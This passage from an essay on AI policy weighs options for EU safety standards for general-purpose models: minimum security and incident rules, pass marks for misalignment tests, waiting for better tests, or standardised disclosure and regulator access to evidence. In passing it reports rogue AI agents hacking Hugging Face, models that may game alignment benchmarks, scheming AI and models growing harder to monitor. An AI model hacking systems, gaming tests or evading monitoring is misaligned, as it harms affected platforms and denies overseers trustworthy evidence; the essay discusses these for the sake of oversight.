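People who want standards soon can point out that harm is already occurring while the science is unsettled. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, mentions a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that such incidents were likely to recur. Competition gives developers a reason to cut testing short, and a common minimum would at least stop the most careless developer from gaining time by doing less than the others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might show which practices will become the minimum expected worldwide.

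Developers can meet much of that minimum without solving the hardest measurement problems, such as detecting a scheming AI. For example, they can protect their models from theft, report a breach within five days and give a risk officer real authority.

The case is weaker for a pass mark on misalignment. Suppose 10 models in 100 are dangerous and a test catches half of them. Five dangerous models get through instead of ten, which reduces the expected harm if nothing else changes. But if customers trust passing models enough to use them twice as widely for risky work, the expected harm is the same as it was without the test. Developers may also train their models to do well on the test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

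### Wait for better tests

Those who would wait to set standards have some support, because an ISO standard can take years to write and then stay unchanged for years more, while AI tests often stop being useful sooner. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become so easy that they no longer distinguished its newer models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A committee that had chosen those tests in 2024 could have published them as a standard after they stopped being useful. Companies would then have spent money on passing them, and dropping them would have looked like weakening the standard. Aviation has kept its code coverage rule for decades with little public evidence of how much it helps.

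While standards bodies wait for the science to be ready, developers keep releasing models. Each developer applies its own test, and whatever the largest ones do becomes normal. There is also no obvious date when the science will be ready, especially if companies don't have to publish the results that would improve it.

The Code requires "state-of-the-art" tests without naming them, which was an attempt to avoid the problem. Its drafters also recommended updating the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in very rare cases. This is better than fixing a weak test in place, but someone still has to decide when a method is no longer state of the art. A small developer may not know when that has happened, and a large one may prefer the method that makes its model look better.

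### Agree on what to show

A committee could instead first specify what developers must report and how they must present their argument. Each developer would list its claims, the evidence for each, the remaining doubts and the conditions that would overturn the conclusion. Specialists who disagree about whether misalignment is likely could still agree on these requirements, just as Grinnell's collectors could fill in the same form without sharing his theory of evolution. Over several years, outsiders could compare developers' predictions with what their models did, and learn which tests should be included in a later standard.

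Cotra gives two good reasons for starting here. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may therefore be premature. Disclosure can already help, however. In METR's May review, the reviewers found the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had described enough of its evidence for someone else to check it.

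A serious objection to relying only on a reporting standard is that a clear report doesn't make a model any safer. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case and was still unsafe, and a developer could follow a reporting standard perfectly while admitting to a risk that most people would reject. The objection is weaker if the law also sets minimum requirements for security, incident reports and outside access, and lets a regulator block a release when the safety argument is poor. For misalignment, this combination looks more defensible than a pass mark nobody can justify or a long wait.

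The hardest problem in setting standards for general-purpose AI models is that the companies hold the best evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid disclosing information that could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, because publishing a way to build stronger models could increase the danger. But readers see the conclusions without most of the reasons for them, and a standards committee can't base a method on evidence it hasn't seen. Even the researchers at both organisations who had the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

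Adding the companies' own engineers to the committee would bring in the knowledge, but also their employers' interest in an easy test. Giving regulators the evidence in confidence is more promising. Under the Code, the AI Office receives each model report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The Office also needs people who can find mistakes in the reports. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff. In a November 2026 open letter, summarised by Uuk, the signatories complained that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

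The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents and asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

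Outside evaluators are also getting more direct access to evidence. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.
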